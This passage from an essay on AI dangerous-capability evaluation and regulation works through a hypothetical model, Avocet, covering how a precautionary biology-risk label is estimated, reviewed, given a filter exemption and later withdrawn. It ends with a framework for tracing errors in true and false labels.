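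The conclusions from any of these tests also depend on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to have outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold only details that would be unsafe to reveal, such as a route to harm that attackers hadn't thought of. The three main assumptions they list for an existing model are that the developer has considered all the relevant routes to harm, that its test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that its testers have brought out what the model can do. Developers who use today's models to forecast the dangers of future ones assume more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for them to stop.

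Barnett and Thiergart say that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They suggest that regulators could then forbid further development. That rule would be severe, because they also think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify some of these assumptions for systems that might cause harm on their own. They are more hopeful about misuse, partly because testers can have better access to the model than attackers do.

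Barnett and Thiergart are mainly worried about false reassurance. To clear a model, a developer has to assume a model that fails the substitute task would also fail at the real one. To report a danger, it has to assume a model that passes could also help with the real task. Avocet's developer should justify both assumptions before its trial, because it doesn't yet know which it will need.

### Avocet's label from announcement to withdrawal

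Suppose Avocet's developer counts the five borderline samples as successes. It announces that it is treating the model as if it had crossed the biology threshold, and that it estimates a 36% chance that Avocet has. Because this label is precautionary, reviewers should ask whether the evidence supports the estimate and whether the developer has imposed the restrictions it promised.

The reviewers recalculate the figure and find it could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, depending on how they classify the borderline samples. The developer had no written rule for classifying them, so it should have published the range. The reviewers also note that 36% could be too low, because the trial covered only one route to a weapon and gave novices four weeks, while a real attacker might take a year. They think the estimate is defensible but more precise than the evidence allows.

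Next, they check the standard of proof. The regulator set the tolerable risk after a public consultation and approved the 10% standard before the trial began. Critics who think 10% is too cautious therefore disagree with the regulator, and the evaluators can't resolve that disagreement by testing Avocet again.

The reviewers then examine the label's effects. They can attribute the new biology filter to the label because the developer had recorded beforehand that it would add one only if the committee applied the label. The developer also predicted that the filter would stop three quarters of attempts to get dangerous help and block 5% of harmless biology questions. After three months, outside testers get dangerous help in 12 of 50 attempts, close to the predicted quarter. But the filter blocks 60 of the 400 harmless questions in a random sample, or 15%.

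The developer then finds that exempting vetted laboratories would cut the blocked share to 4% without making the filter easier for attackers to bypass. If we extend the test of necessity from evaluations to restrictions, the original filter fails it, because a less burdensome filter would work equally well. The developer should keep the label and add the exemption to the filter.

A vaccine company that still objects should know where to complain. It could dispute the evidence with the outside reviewers, and the threshold or the standard of proof with the regulator. It could dispute the filter with the developer, and appeal the developer's decision to the regulator. People who think the label is too weak should have the same rights. Otherwise, the developer would hear mostly from customers who want fewer restrictions.

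Six months later, the developer completes a second trial with 600 more novices. It fixed that number in advance so that it couldn't stop as soon as the results looked favourable. Across both trials, 80 of 400 novices succeeded with Avocet and 64 of 400 without it, still counting the five borderline samples as successes. The gain is now 4 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 9.3, and the chance that it is really 10 points or more is about 1%. Because that is below the 10% standard, the developer withdraws the label and publishes its reasons.

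The first label was still justified when the developer issued it. Reaching an answer with confidence can be expensive, since the second trial alone had almost four times as many participants as the real laboratory trial of 2025. For a widely used model, that expense might be proportionate if the filter was blocking much useful research. A small developer might do better to keep the label and improve the exemptions.

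### Locating the fault

Reviewers can't always wait for a second trial, and they may learn whether a label had good or bad effects before they can judge whether it was true. Once they have reason to think it was true or false, the table shows where to look.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| **True label** | Perhaps no fault, but the benefit may have come from something else | The attached policy, the threshold or chance |
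| **False label** | Chance, or a threshold that is too high | The test or chance |

When a true label has bad effects, reviewers should first ask whether a different policy would have avoided them. The vaccine laboratory that lost access to Curlew could have kept that access under a better blocking rule, so the policy was at fault. The case of the attackers who got their idea from the announcement about Heron is less clear. If the developer could have delayed the announcement until its safeguards were ready, its announcement policy was at fault. If nobody could reasonably have expected an attack, the result may have been bad luck.

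The threshold is more likely to be the problem if even the best policy does more harm than good. Suppose the rule-writers had set Avocet's threshold at 2 points, and another model truly raised novices' success by 3 points. By the earlier calculation, that model would add 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack, less than a third of what the regulator tolerates. Even a well-designed filter could then hinder researchers more than it protected anybody. The test and the label would both be correct, but the rule-writers should raise the threshold.

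When a false label has bad effects, the test is the first thing to suspect. A test of 200 textbook questions gave Curlew a false label, which delayed the laboratory by six months. Under Messick's condition, that delay counts against the test's validity. If a power failure had caused the delay instead, the label would still have been false, but the delay wouldn't have been a further objection to the test.

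A false label with good effects is the easiest to misread, because nobody has a reason to complain. Plover's label was wrong and its committee was lucky, but the developer might still learn something from the result. If the extra security was cheap and protected every model stored beside Plover, the threshold for that safeguard was probably too high.

Accuracy and effects should also be judged separately when a developer clears a dangerous model. If researchers use the model to design a vaccine, that benefit doesn't make the test any more accurate. If an attacker uses it, reviewers should find out whether the testers missed the capability or measured it correctly but set the threshold too high.

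Even a good test will sometimes produce a false label by chance, so reviewers should compare a developer's record with the test's expected error rate. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. Among 12 harmless models, it will flag at least two about 34% of the time, so two false labels are no reason to replace the test. It will flag five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so a developer with five false labels should assume its test is worse than it believed and look for the cause.
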